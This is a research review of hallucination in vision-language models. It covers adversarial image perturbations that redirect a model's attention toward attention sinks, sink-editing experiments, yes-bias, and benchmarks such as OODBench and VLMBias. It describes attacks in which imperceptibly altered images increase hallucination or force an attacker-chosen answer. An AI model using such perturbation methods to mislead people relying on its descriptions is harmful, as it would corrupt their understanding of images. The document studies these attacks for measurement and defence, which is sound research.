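If hallucination means output that the image does not support, then the ambulance is a hallucination. CHAIR would likewise count a cat in the caption of a dog photograph as a hallucination, whatever the cause. This is the sensible standard for measuring harm, since the cause doesn't change how badly the description misleads someone relying on it.

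The word "hallucination" can mislead as an explanation of this failure, though. The model's answer depends closely on the image, including differences no person can see, whereas the usual complaint about a hallucinating model is that it relies too little on the image. The pixels may even contain some support for the answer. When Nie and colleagues amplified the changes their attack had made, they could make out contours of the target objects. The encoder had given heavy weight to a faint trace that a person would overlook.

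Increasing the weight on visual tokens should help when a learned prior has outweighed good visual evidence, but when the encoder's output is wrong, it would give the error more influence. Training the encoder on altered images addresses the cause more directly, though it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. Attacks that target the model's attention instead of the encoder's vectors need a different defence.

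Partial replacement is hard to attribute to the encoder or the language model alone. The woman came from one clip, and the knife and the peeling came from the other, so the language model was reporting what it had received, even though neither clip showed that combination. The banana is harder to explain that way. It is a reasonable guess from a long object and a peeling motion, and the language model may well have supplied it from its learned prior. If so, the attack corrupted the language model's input, and the language model then added an object that the input did not contain.

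## Image changes aimed at the model's attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, altered photographs so that the language model's attention, while it wrote a caption, would follow a pattern they had often seen just before hallucinated text. They did not choose a false object for the model to report, as an attacker must to make it report a tank as an ambulance. If the attack worked, each model would make more of the errors it was already prone to.

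The models they attacked date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The attack is based on the theory that attention sinks, tokens with little meaning that receive a large share of attention, lead a model to make too little use of the image. Researchers have since tested versions of this theory on much newer models, with mixed results.

### How answers move from description to inference

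Wang and colleagues noticed that the answers GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA's training usually begin by describing the picture and end with a general summary, trivial details or ideas that the picture only suggests. They measured this shift with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a sentence. The score dropped clearly after the first few sentences in LLaVA's training answers and in a second dataset. It declined in the same way in captions by InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

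A true sentence can have a low CLIPScore. "They seem to be enjoying a quiet afternoon" may be true of a photograph but match it poorly, and CLIP often misses small details in an image. Still, the decline in scores suggests that later sentences depend less on the image, which leaves more room for error.

The researchers then looked for sinks within the captions, which are tokens that most later tokens attended to heavily. Sinks tended to appear where the CLIPScore fell. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5 percent of them were tokens without content, such as punctuation marks and articles. Their internal vectors were also closer than those of other tokens to the average vector of the whole input, including both image and question. Wang and colleagues infer that a sink acts as a rough summary of the input, and that details of the image get lost because later words draw on this summary.

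The account is plausible, but the same observations can be explained more simply. Full stops and commas separate statements, so they would appear where the text shifts from description to inference even if they did nothing to cause the shift.

### What the attack rewards

The attack repeatedly adjusts the photograph's pixels while the model captions the current version. It first picks the caption token most similar to the average of the input, since that token seems most likely to become a sink. One part of the objective increases the attention that later tokens put on this token. The other makes the token more similar to the average of the input, but only up to a limit, because the researchers wanted an incomplete summary. Neither part specifies an object or requires the caption to be false.

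In one run on LLaVA-1.5, the chosen token shifted from the word "item" to a comma. During the run, the caption gained a cup and a woman that were not in the photograph and wrongly described a man as holding a bowl.

### How much more the models invented

GPT-4 checked each sentence of the captions against detailed annotations of the photograph. The table gives the percentage of sentences it marked as containing a hallucination. The models generated these captions with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable.

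| Model | Original image | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91 | 64.92 | 68.41 | 66.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62 | 60.26 | 62.36 | 65.07 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13 | 61.42 | 61.02 | 64.59 |
| Shikra | 52.95 | 56.04 | 57.88 | 56.31 |

More than half of all sentences counted as hallucinated even on the original images. The attack added 0.6 to 6.5 points, but a larger perturbation budget did not always add more, and some scores fell. LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucinated words fell from 71.68 percent on the original images to 68.17 percent at 2/255, then rose to 75.08 percent at 8/255. Even at 8/255, the average caption contained fewer hallucinated words than on the original images (75 instead of 79) because captions were shorter.

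The decoding method affected the result more than the attack did. On unaltered images, LLaVA-1.5's baseline was 59.62 percent with beam search and 45.17 percent when it took the most probable token at each step. The attack at 8/255 raised the lower figure to 53.04 percent, still below the beam search baseline.

In one test, random noise of at most 2/255 raised MiniGPT-4's share of hallucinated sentences by 5.22 points, nearly as much as the best attack on that model, so any single difference of a few points is weak evidence that an attack works. The results taken together are better evidence that the attack had a real, though usually modest, effect. Across four models, three budgets and three ways of choosing words, it raised the share in all 36 comparisons, while random noise raised it in only 15.

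Two human experts also found that hallucinations increased, but their estimate for LLaVA-1.5 was smaller than GPT-4's, at 5.14 points (from 42.44 to 47.58 percent) compared with 7.87. For MiniGPT-4 the two estimates were close, at 2.78 and 2.96 points. GPT-4 gave higher baselines than the experts, probably because it counted some true statements as hallucinations when the annotations did not mention them.

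The largest effect came from photographs altered using LLaVA-1.5 and then shown to Shikra. Shikra's share of hallucinated sentences rose 10.90 points to 63.85 percent, and its share of hallucinated words rose 12.74 points to 65.90 percent. In the same test, attacks computed on Shikra itself raised its share of hallucinated sentences by at most 4.93 points. It is odd that an attack designed around one model's attention works better on another model, though the two share a type of CLIP encoder. By contrast, photographs altered using InstructBLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, whose share of hallucinated sentences went from 59.62 to 59.42 percent.

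Two commercial models of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, produced 3.40 and 5.32 points more hallucinated words, respectively. Short answers also became less accurate, though less consistently. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions needing general knowledge fell from 60.00 to 52.33 percent at 8/255, but one set of altered photographs raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy by 3 points.

### Whether sinks in the caption cause the errors

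Wang and colleagues' own tests give some reason to doubt that the attack works through sinks. As a defence, they stopped each caption just before a detected sink. On original images, this reduced InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words from 77.27 to 52.56 percent, which fits the idea that text after a sink is less reliable, though MiniGPT-4's share fell only from 56.02 to 53.67 percent. But altering the images still raised InstructBLIP's share in the shortened captions to 69.99 percent, a rise of 17.43 points, compared with 0.85 points in full captions under the same budget. Full captions had less room to get worse, and the detector may have missed some sinks. Even so, if the attack worked through sinks, stopping the captions before them should have removed most of its effect.

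The attack also worked against OPERA, a method that penalises sink patterns while the model generates text. With OPERA running, MiniGPT-4's share of hallucinated sentences rose from 43.71 to as much as 60.78 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA only catches sinks that arise naturally. Another possible explanation is that the altered pixels damaged the encoder's output. The attack can influence attention only through pixels that the encoder processes first, and it transferred better between models with the same type of encoder. Random noise is too weak a control to rule this out. A better control would be an optimised change that disturbs the encoder just as much without producing a sink.

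Later work has tied sinks in captions more closely to hallucination, but mostly by correlation. Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, found that 88.4 percent of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink. This figure means little without the corresponding one for correctly named objects, because they counted punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and" as sinks, and these are everywhere in a caption. If a sink appeared at every seventh position, five of the six tokens between two sinks, or 83 percent, would fall within the window whether or not they were hallucinated. New objects also tend to follow a comma or an "and", so many of the words that could be hallucinations would fall within the window anyway.

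Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KVSmooth*, go further and call sinks the root cause of object hallucination. They first examined captions of 200 images. As a caption went on, the model's scores for objects in the picture fell and its scores for hallucinated objects rose. The scores for hallucinated objects were also slightly higher at tokens that spread their attention widely, and such tokens tend to become sinks. The researchers describe this correlation as weak.

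Their repair is more impressive. It blends each token's stored vectors with those of earlier tokens, more strongly for likely sinks. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 41.8 to 18.2 percent, while F1 for the objects named rose from 77.5 to 79.2, so the captions didn't improve merely by naming fewer objects. But the blending also affects ordinary tokens, so the improvement could come from a general steadying of the model's internal state rather than from its effect on sinks.

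### Sinks among the visual tokens

Sinks also occur among the visual tokens, often on patches of background, and there researchers have been able to remove them and see what happens. How much a sink matters depends on more than its attention weight. Each token also has a value vector $v_j$, and the output of one set of attention weights for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j.$$

An attention sink with 60 percent of the weight adds almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero. It also doesn't shift the balance between text and image, because the other tokens divide the remaining 40 percent in the same ratio as they would without it. Such a token is useful to the model because attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the input is relevant.

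Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten fairly recent models and found strong image sinks in seven. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per photograph received 66 percent of all attention on the image. The language model seems to determine much of how strong the sinks are. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same visual encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2 and 24 percent of the attention on the image, respectively.

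The researchers then edited the sinks' keys, the vectors $k_j$ that determine how much attention a token attracts, and left their values unchanged. In four models, the sinks lost their attention and accuracy changed by at most 3 points on V*, a test about small details in large photographs. Most of the freed attention went to the language model's own sink in the text rather than to other parts of the image. When the researchers forced it onto the image, attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

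This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and it counts against the simple idea that image sinks cause errors by drawing attention away from the right place. It also shows that attention maps can be very misleading. Before the edit, the most-attended patch in these four models never lay on the object in question. Afterwards it did in 16 to 72 percent of images, but the models' answers hardly changed. However, the test used questions with short answers, and the results might differ for long captions.

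Gemma-4 behaved differently. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to others within a limited distance, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the sink at the start of the text. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary size. Weakening these sinks changed between 4 and 22 percent of answers, depending on model size, but lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points. For text-only models, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a hallucination detector on attention to sinks, and it relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors.

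Differences between sinks may also explain why opposite repairs can both seem to work. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) moves attention from image sinks to other visual tokens, and a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), credits methods of this kind with reducing hallucination. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues) instead tries to reduce hallucination by strengthening image sinks in the early layers. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some image sinks originate in the visual encoder and others in the language model. Both kinds drew more than seven times the attention of an ordinary visual token in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, but the researchers think the encoder's sinks carry useful information, so suppressing those would do harm.

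More attention to the image isn't always safer. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack in which the altered image gains influence over the answer at the expense of the text, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to many different questions.

### Attention to the start of the prompt

The largest attention sinks usually come before the image, in the first token and the general instructions that open every prompt. Earlier studies found that this opening often receives over 70 percent of a vision-language model's attention. Chan, Suresh and colleagues tested whether this contributes to yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question, in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026). They moved attention between the opening, the image and the question in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers.

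Suppose the opening gets 70 percent of the attention, the image 20 and the question 10. Redistributing the opening's share proportionally raises the image to 67 percent and the question to 33. Deleting that share without redistributing it leaves them at 20 and 10. The table shows the results, in percent, on HallusionBench, a set of paired questions about charts, illusions and other difficult images. The correct answer was "yes" for 42.17 percent of the questions. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of random answers with the same share of "yes".

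| Change to attention | Answers "yes" | Accuracy | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.80 | 45.64 | 43.8 |
| Opening deleted | 89.27 | 45.74 | 43.9 |
| Question to image | 83.39 | 47.21 | 44.8 |
| Opening to image | 65.82 | 51.52 | 47.5 |
| Opening to image and question | 59.62 | 53.31 | 48.5 |
| Opening to question | 39.12 | 58.04 | 51.7 |

Moving attention from the opening of the input to the question worked better than moving it to the image, so neglect of the image cannot be the whole problem. Removing that attention without moving it elsewhere did almost nothing, so the improvement came from increasing the weight on the rest of the input. But in each of the last two rows, random answers would achieve roughly three fifths of the accuracy gain just by saying "yes" less often.

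Chan and colleagues argue that attention to the opening makes the model rely on a coarse impression of its input, which is good enough for recognising a landmark but not for comparing details. In support, they found that the image and text vectors became less similar after the change. Most of their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the change makes the model more likely to answer "no". On POPE's adversarial questions, where LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" too often, accuracy rose from 82.23 to 85.10 percent. On the random questions, where its answers were already balanced, accuracy fell from 90.40 to 88.70. Accuracy also fell from 78.98 to 72.83 on MME, a broad test of recognition and knowledge where the model already answered "yes" too rarely.

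When the choice was between A and B instead of yes and no, the same change made little difference (68.94 against 69.33 percent). In one example, the researchers asked whether a picture of a pizza with strawberries showed a normal scene. The model's answer switched from "yes" to "no", but its explanation called the topping untypical both times, so it had apparently detected the oddity even when it answered "yes".

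The effect depends heavily on the model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B also improved on most tests, but its accuracy on MME fell from 75.70 to 40.61 percent, which is worse than guessing. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, redistributing the opening's attention increased the share of "yes" answers on three of five tests. Qwen2-VL-7B gained less than half a percent on any test. Chan and colleagues suspect that training Qwen's encoder and language model together had already improved its use of attention.

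Newer models have shown similarly small gains on POPE from another change to attention. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) weakened the part of every token's key that points in the same direction as the first sink's key. This also changes how the image and question tokens compete with one another, which editing the sink alone does not do. Accuracy on POPE rose from 61.2 to 63.1 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 80.9 to 81.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 86.3 to 86.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but fell from 84.3 to 84.2 for Gemma-3-4B. The models reasoned before answering, and unfinished or ambiguous responses counted as wrong, so some of LLaVA-OneVision's improvement may have come from clearer answers rather than better use of the image.

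## Familiar objects in unusual settings

Models also make mistakes on unaltered photographs. OODBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in February 2026, includes a photograph of a skateboard made of cake, and GPT-4o answered a question about the skateboard wrongly. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that are unusual in some way, with 22,000 labeled simple and 18,000 labeled hard.

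Some of these objects have little to do with the main scene, such as a handbag on a fence behind a horse. Others matter to the scene but have an unusual form, like the skateboard cake. Lin and colleagues expect models to have trouble with both because of their training. Captions mostly name the main subject of a photograph, so models get little practice in connecting a background handbag with the word "handbag". Nearly all the skateboards in the training images had wheels and a wooden deck.

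Computer vision researchers had tested similar changes before. *OOD-CV* (2022) collected photographs of ten familiar categories in unusual poses, shapes, textures, contexts and weather, and found that some of these changes hurt accuracy much more than others. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023) was an early test of vision-language models on both shifted and adversarial inputs. OODBench is much larger because it largely automated the selection of items, and the validity of its results depends on that selection.

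### Choosing items by how well image and word match

The selection uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) as a measure of familiarity. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of a concept's probability given this image to its probability across all images. Even a common object can therefore have a low PMI with a particular photograph.

Take the horse and the handbag. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a caption would mention the object.

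| Concept | Any photograph | This photograph | Ratio | PMI (bits) | Share of all ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| Handbag | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so the researchers used scores from two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, as a stand-in for PMI. Scaling the scores of all candidate concepts to add up to 1 removes the unknown term that depends only on the image and gives the shares in the last column.

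The procedure then flags an object if its score is below 0.05 or if any other category scores higher. The handbag meets both conditions. An item is hard if both CLIP and BLIP-2 flag the object, and simple if only one does. The researchers checked samples of the flagged items by hand against the definition.

Lin and colleagues seem to have applied the second test more sparingly than its literal wording, which would flag every object in a photograph except one. When they lowered the first test's threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, the number of hard questions from one collection fell from 9,882 to 4,274. That couldn't have happened if the second test had already flagged nearly everything.

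The score also depends on what else is in the picture. If the horse were absent and its ratio fell from 45 to 0.5, the handbag's share would rise from 0.04 to 0.36, although its own PMI had not changed. The selection therefore favours crowded scenes and dominant subjects. It initially flagged about 9,000 image-object pairs in the 5,000 MSCOCO validation photographs, or nearly two per photograph, so most of the flagged objects are probably not very unusual.

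Lin and colleagues also chose how many models to use for scoring. Accuracy was highest with one scoring model, lowest with two, and in between with three or four. They kept two because they took the lowest accuracy as the best match to the real blind spots of vision-language models. But choosing the setting with the lowest accuracy also guarantees a harder benchmark. Which models did the scoring mattered less. Replacing one or both changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points.

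### What the ten models missed

The photographs come from MSCOCO, from LVIS, which has much finer categories, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, two collections of street scenes for self-driving car research. For each object, the researchers asked two questions with opposite answers, "Does this image contain a handbag?" and "Does this image not contain a handbag?" A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50 percent. For comparison, they used random pairs of images and categories, excluding any that the selection had flagged.

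The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of hard items for which the model answered "no" to the direct question, calculated from the recall figures. (For DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL, the published precision and recall columns appear to have changed places, and the table corrects for this.)

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard | Denied the object, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
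| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 | 48.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 50.4 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 34.1 |
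| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 29.0 |

Every model scored 21 to 34 points lower on hard items than on ordinary ones. The two closed models, Gemini and GPT-4o, did no better on the hard items than the best small open models. Larger size did not clearly help either. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion version on hard items from MSCOCO (80.6 against 77.7 percent), nuScenes (64.0 against 57.6) and Cityscapes (81.2 against 75.4), and scored lower only on LVIS. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

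The unusual object in OODBench is, by definition, always in the photograph. A model that denies it is there makes an omission, not a hallucination in the narrow sense of saying "yes" to an absent object. Lin and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any disagreement between an answer and an image, and so describe GPT-4o's wrong answers on hard items as hallucinations. Omissions can be just as dangerous as hallucinations, for instance when a car's software misses a pedestrian, but making a model more cautious about naming objects would make omissions worse.

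Some of the errors may have little to do with vision. LLaVA-NeXT answered "no" to the direct question for 58.5 percent of hard items but "yes" to the negated question for only 15.0 percent. A consistent model would give those two answers equally often, so LLaVA-NeXT answered "no" to both questions for at least 43.5 percent of the items. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, answering "yes" to both for at least 11.7 percent. The accuracy scores therefore combine failures to recognize the object, a preference for one answer, and errors in interpreting the word "not". The rate of denial in the last column excludes the negated question, but a preference for "no" still raises it.

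Lin and colleagues also tested whether the damage grows as questions get harder. They chose photographs with at least two labelled categories of object and asked whether each object was present, how many there were, and whether one outnumbered the other. A model earned a point for a comparison only if it had also counted correctly. The table shows the percentage of points earned by three models.

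| Model and items | Existence | Counting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 94.8 | 48.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o, hard | 76.4 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 91.4 | 58.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemini, hard | 72.3 | 42.8 | 27.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ordinary | 81.4 | 38.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, hard | 44.2 | 21.7 | 13.5 |

The drop in points was largest for existence, although Lin and colleagues write that it was largest for comparisons. The relative drop did not grow steadily from existence to counting to comparison in any of the three models. GPT-4o, for example, lost 19 percent of its score on existence, 25 percent on counting and 21 percent on comparison. The simplest explanation is that the unusual setting mainly makes objects harder to recognize and adds little difficulty once the model has found them. A model that misses the handbag cannot count handbags.

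Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy on hard items from 63.5 to 73.5 percent for Gemini and from 59.1 to 69.3 percent for InternVL2. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0 to 78.1 percent.

### Unusual, merely hard, or mislabelled

It is unclear whether anything in OODBench lies outside the models' training distribution. *LAION-C* (2025) raised this problem for an older test, ImageNet-C, which distorts photographs with blur, compression and similar damage. Web images already contain plenty of such damage, so most of these distortions are no longer new to models trained on web images. *LAION-C* therefore introduced six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. Gemini and GPT-4o had difficulty with these, but *LAION-C* also reports that the best models now match or beat the best human observers.

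The main objection to OODBench is that its items are simply hard to recognize rather than out-of-distribution. It selects objects that get low scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, and those may just be small, half hidden or blurred. A handbag behind a horse is also much less unusual than an artificial distortion, and the web must contain many such photographs.

Lin and colleagues' best reply is evidence that training annotations rarely named such objects. They took 50 open models whose documented training data included MSCOCO's training photographs and flagged objects in those photographs using the same selection method. For each flagged object, they checked whether any caption, conversation or other annotation in a model's training data named it in that photograph. At the upper end of the margin of error, the share named was at most 5 percent for 49 of the 50 models and at most 2 percent for 27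 of them. A separate statistical comparison suggested that the flagged objects in the training and test photographs were alike.

This is good evidence that the objects are rarely described, but they still appeared in pictures the models had seen. A model can also learn about handbags in the background from other photographs whose captions mention them. The statistics are also less decisive than they look, because the 50 models belong to only about a dozen families, and related models tend to share training data. The claim is plausible if "out-of-distribution" means "seldom put into words during training", but the check doesn't establish that the objects were seldom seen.

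Their second reply is that merely hard items affect models differently. To find such items, they ran an object detector on MSCOCO photographs and kept the detections about which it was least certain. They then gave nine vision-language models both sets. The average loss of accuracy was almost the same, 18.8 points on OODBench's hard MSCOCO items and 19.2 on the detector's. But the losses on OODBench were more uniform, between 11.8 and 27.7 points, compared with 6.0 to 33.2 points on the detector's items. Models that lost much on one set tended to lose little on the other, with a correlation of −0.65 that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Only 206 items appeared in both sets, or 4.1 percent of OODBench's and 7.8 percent of the detector's. (The paper gives these shares as 0.04 and 0.08 percent, apparently a slip.)

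So different inputs are difficult for the detector and the contrastive models. That would probably be true of any two selection methods, and it doesn't show that unfamiliarity is the cause. A detector examines small regions one at a time, while CLIP matches a whole photograph with a phrase, so CLIP may give a low score to a clear handbag that takes up little of the picture. A more convincing test would keep the object's size and sharpness the same and change only its surroundings.

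Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a search for pairs in which the image and label match poorly tends to find labelling mistakes too. Neuhaus and Hein found many wrong "yes" labels even in POPE, which was built without such a search. Checking only a sample of the labels would leave many of these mistakes in place. Other labels are debatable, since a careful person might well say that a cake shaped like a skateboard isn't a skateboard.

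The hard LVIS items look particularly suspicious. All ten models scored below 50 percent on them, from 34.6 percent for InternVL2 to 49.1 for Qwen2-VL, although guessing would give 50. On ordinary LVIS items, the same models scored between 85 and 94 percent. Failing to see the objects would explain scores near 50, but a model has to contradict the label consistently to score well below that. This could happen because the objects are tiny and have obscure names, so a model confidently denies they are present, or because the labels are wrong. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) treated a similar pattern in its own questions as a reason to check the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed items on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and the researchers dropped the 835 it flagged.

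Despite these doubts, OODBench shows that a high score on ordinary questions can hide many omissions. It gives less evidence about where the omissions arise. CLIP's low scores suggest that contrastive encoders represent these objects weakly, which would make the failures a kind of alignment error. If so, models built on CLIP should show the largest drops on hard items. But LLaVA-NeXT, which uses a CLIP encoder, scored 21.6 points lower on hard items than on ordinary ones, while InternVL2.5, which uses a different encoder, scored 33.2 points lower. A learned prior may also contribute, since a model trained on text that rarely mentions handbags near horses may be more likely to answer "no" when the visual evidence is faint.

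### Hallucinations that the scene suggests

The same expectations can produce hallucinations when the scene suggests an object that isn't there. Mohammad and Younis measured how strongly individual models depend on cues, which they define as features of the input that can point to the wrong answer, such as the surrounding scene or text in the image. They wanted to predict which models would fail on a new collection of images without running the models on it.

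They too used PMI, but between pairs of objects instead of between an image and a word. For each category, they took the five other categories with the highest PMI as its partners. Forks, for example, might have knives and plates as partners. A question about an absent fork counts as misleading if at least two of the fork's partners are in the photograph.

One study measured a model's reliance on the scene using 100 labelled MSCOCO photographs. Image-editing software was used to erase every example of an object while leaving the objects that usually appear with it. The model was then asked whether the erased object was present and, as a control, whether an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited photograph was present. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 for an erased fork and 0.05 for a giraffe, its reliance is the difference, 0.30. Subtracting the control removes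 any general tendency to say "yes" and any effect of the editing that applies to both questions. Traces of the erased fork could still affect the answer, but in checks on two models, comparable edits that should not have affected the answer changed it only about a tenth as much.

This experiment is closer to the controlled test that OODBench lacks, because the experimenters change one thing and measure the result. It supports the view that learned priors cause some hallucinations. But it doesn't show that a model with high reliance has an unusually strong prior, because weak visual evidence would also produce high reliance.

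The predicted error on a new collection is

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{reliance} \times \text{share of misleading questions},$$

with one such product for each cue. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5 percent and a reliance of 0.30, and model B has an ordinary error of 9 percent and a reliance of 0.05. If 60 percent of the questions in the new collection mislead, A should be wrong on 5 + 18 = 23 percent and B on 9 + 3 = 12 percent. A is the better choice only while fewer than 16 percent of questions mislead.

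A separate detector estimates the share of misleading questions, and a labelled sample of 650 to 1,200 questions is used to correct its count for errors. For example, if the detector flags 56 percent of all questions, and in the sample it catches 80 percent of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest, the corrected share is (0.56 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.60.

Reliance predicted hallucination fairly well. Across 18 models, its rank correlation with the rate of false "yes" answers on unedited MSCOCO photographs was 0.78, or 0.77 after controlling for each model's general tendency to answer "yes". Across 30 models, the correlation was 0.59 on DASH-B photographs that did not contain the object in question. The general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor on those photographs, at 0.70. Methods based on the models' confidence often did better on MSCOCO, with correlations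 as high as 0.88, but they require running every model on the new images.

Ordinary accuracy did little to predict hallucinations about plausible objects. When the same 18 models were ranked by these hallucinations and by their errors on random objects, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.15). POPE was also unreliable for choosing a model. On collections where most questions were misleading, the model with the lowest POPE error had an error rate 3 to 21 points higher than the best available model, depending on the source of the photographs.

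In their strictest test, Mohammad and Younis chose a model before testing it on new images, for which 80 percent of the questions were misleading. On images from two large collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, the model they chose was wrong on 18.8 percent of questions, while the one with the lowest ordinary error was wrong on 30.4 percent. They had also predicted an improvement on MSCOCO, but the two choices performed about equally there, with errors of 6.4 and 6.6 percent.

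The MSCOCO result is informative because models made few errors there to begin with. On average, they answered 7.7 percent of the MSCOCO questions incorrectly, compared with 28.3 percent on OpenImages and 25.4 percent on Objects365. Familiarity may partly explain the gap, since many open models trained on MSCOCO photographs and their labels. Objects missing from the labels of the larger collections may also account for some of it. If familiarity is the main reason, tests on MSCOCO, including POPE, make models look less dependent on context than they are elsewhere.

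A simple alternative to the method is to run the candidates on labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. With 650 such questions, this came within 0.4 points of the method on OpenImages and Objects365, and 100 questions were enough to beat it on MSCOCO. The method's advantage is that one labelled sample can serve many test sets from the same source, whether or not most of their questions are misleading.

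A model's reliance on one cue poorly predicts its reliance on another. Across the 18 models, reliance on the scene and reliance on text pasted into the image had a correlation of −0.34, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. A model that isn't misled by a suggestive table setting may still be misled by a written label, so a single score for robustness under shift would hide a difference that matters when choosing a model.

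## Counting the legs of altered animals

When a model says there is no handbag behind the horse, it may have missed the handbag, or it may simply be biased toward answering "no". A picture of a five-legged puma is more informative because the wrong answer can indicate the cause. A model that counts badly might answer three or six, while a model that relies on its learned prior that pumas have four legs will answer four.

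*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) builds a test on this idea. Its bias rate is the share of answers that match the usual count, which is wrong for the altered picture. A high bias rate shows that the learned prior affects the answer. As with the kitchen fork, though, the model may rely on the prior only because the visual evidence is weak, so researchers have also looked for the correct count inside the model.

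### Familiar subjects with one part changed

The test, VLMBias, contains 1,392 images from seven domains. Image generators produced the photorealistic pictures of animals and logos, code drew the rest, and people rejected any image that looked poor or debatable. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Vo and colleagues first showed five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) 66 unaltered pictures. All five identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. The table shows the models' average results on the test itself, in percent.

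| Domain | Change | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, rings or similar parts | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 |
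| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the right answer | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Mean | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The mean accuracy of 17.05 percent overstates how well the models counted, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, and half of those pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, mean accuracy is 11.4 percent and the mean bias rate is 80.1 percent. On the illusions alone, the models were right 78.02 percent of the time on the classic pictures and 23.74 percent on the altered ones. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise reports that many models give the same answer to a well-known illusion even after a change to the picture makes that answer wrong.

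Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to 78 participants. Those who had two seconds to look counted the legs correctly in 93.75 percent of the pictures, and those who had a fifth of a second did so in 50 percent. The pictures are therefore not ambiguous, although people who get only a glimpse also tend to give the usual number of legs.

The models also seem to have done better when the change was easier to see. They scored 17.57 percent on shoe logos but 0.44 percent on car logos, which usually take up much less of the photograph. Yet tripling the width of the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised mean accuracy only from 15.43 to 18.28 percent.

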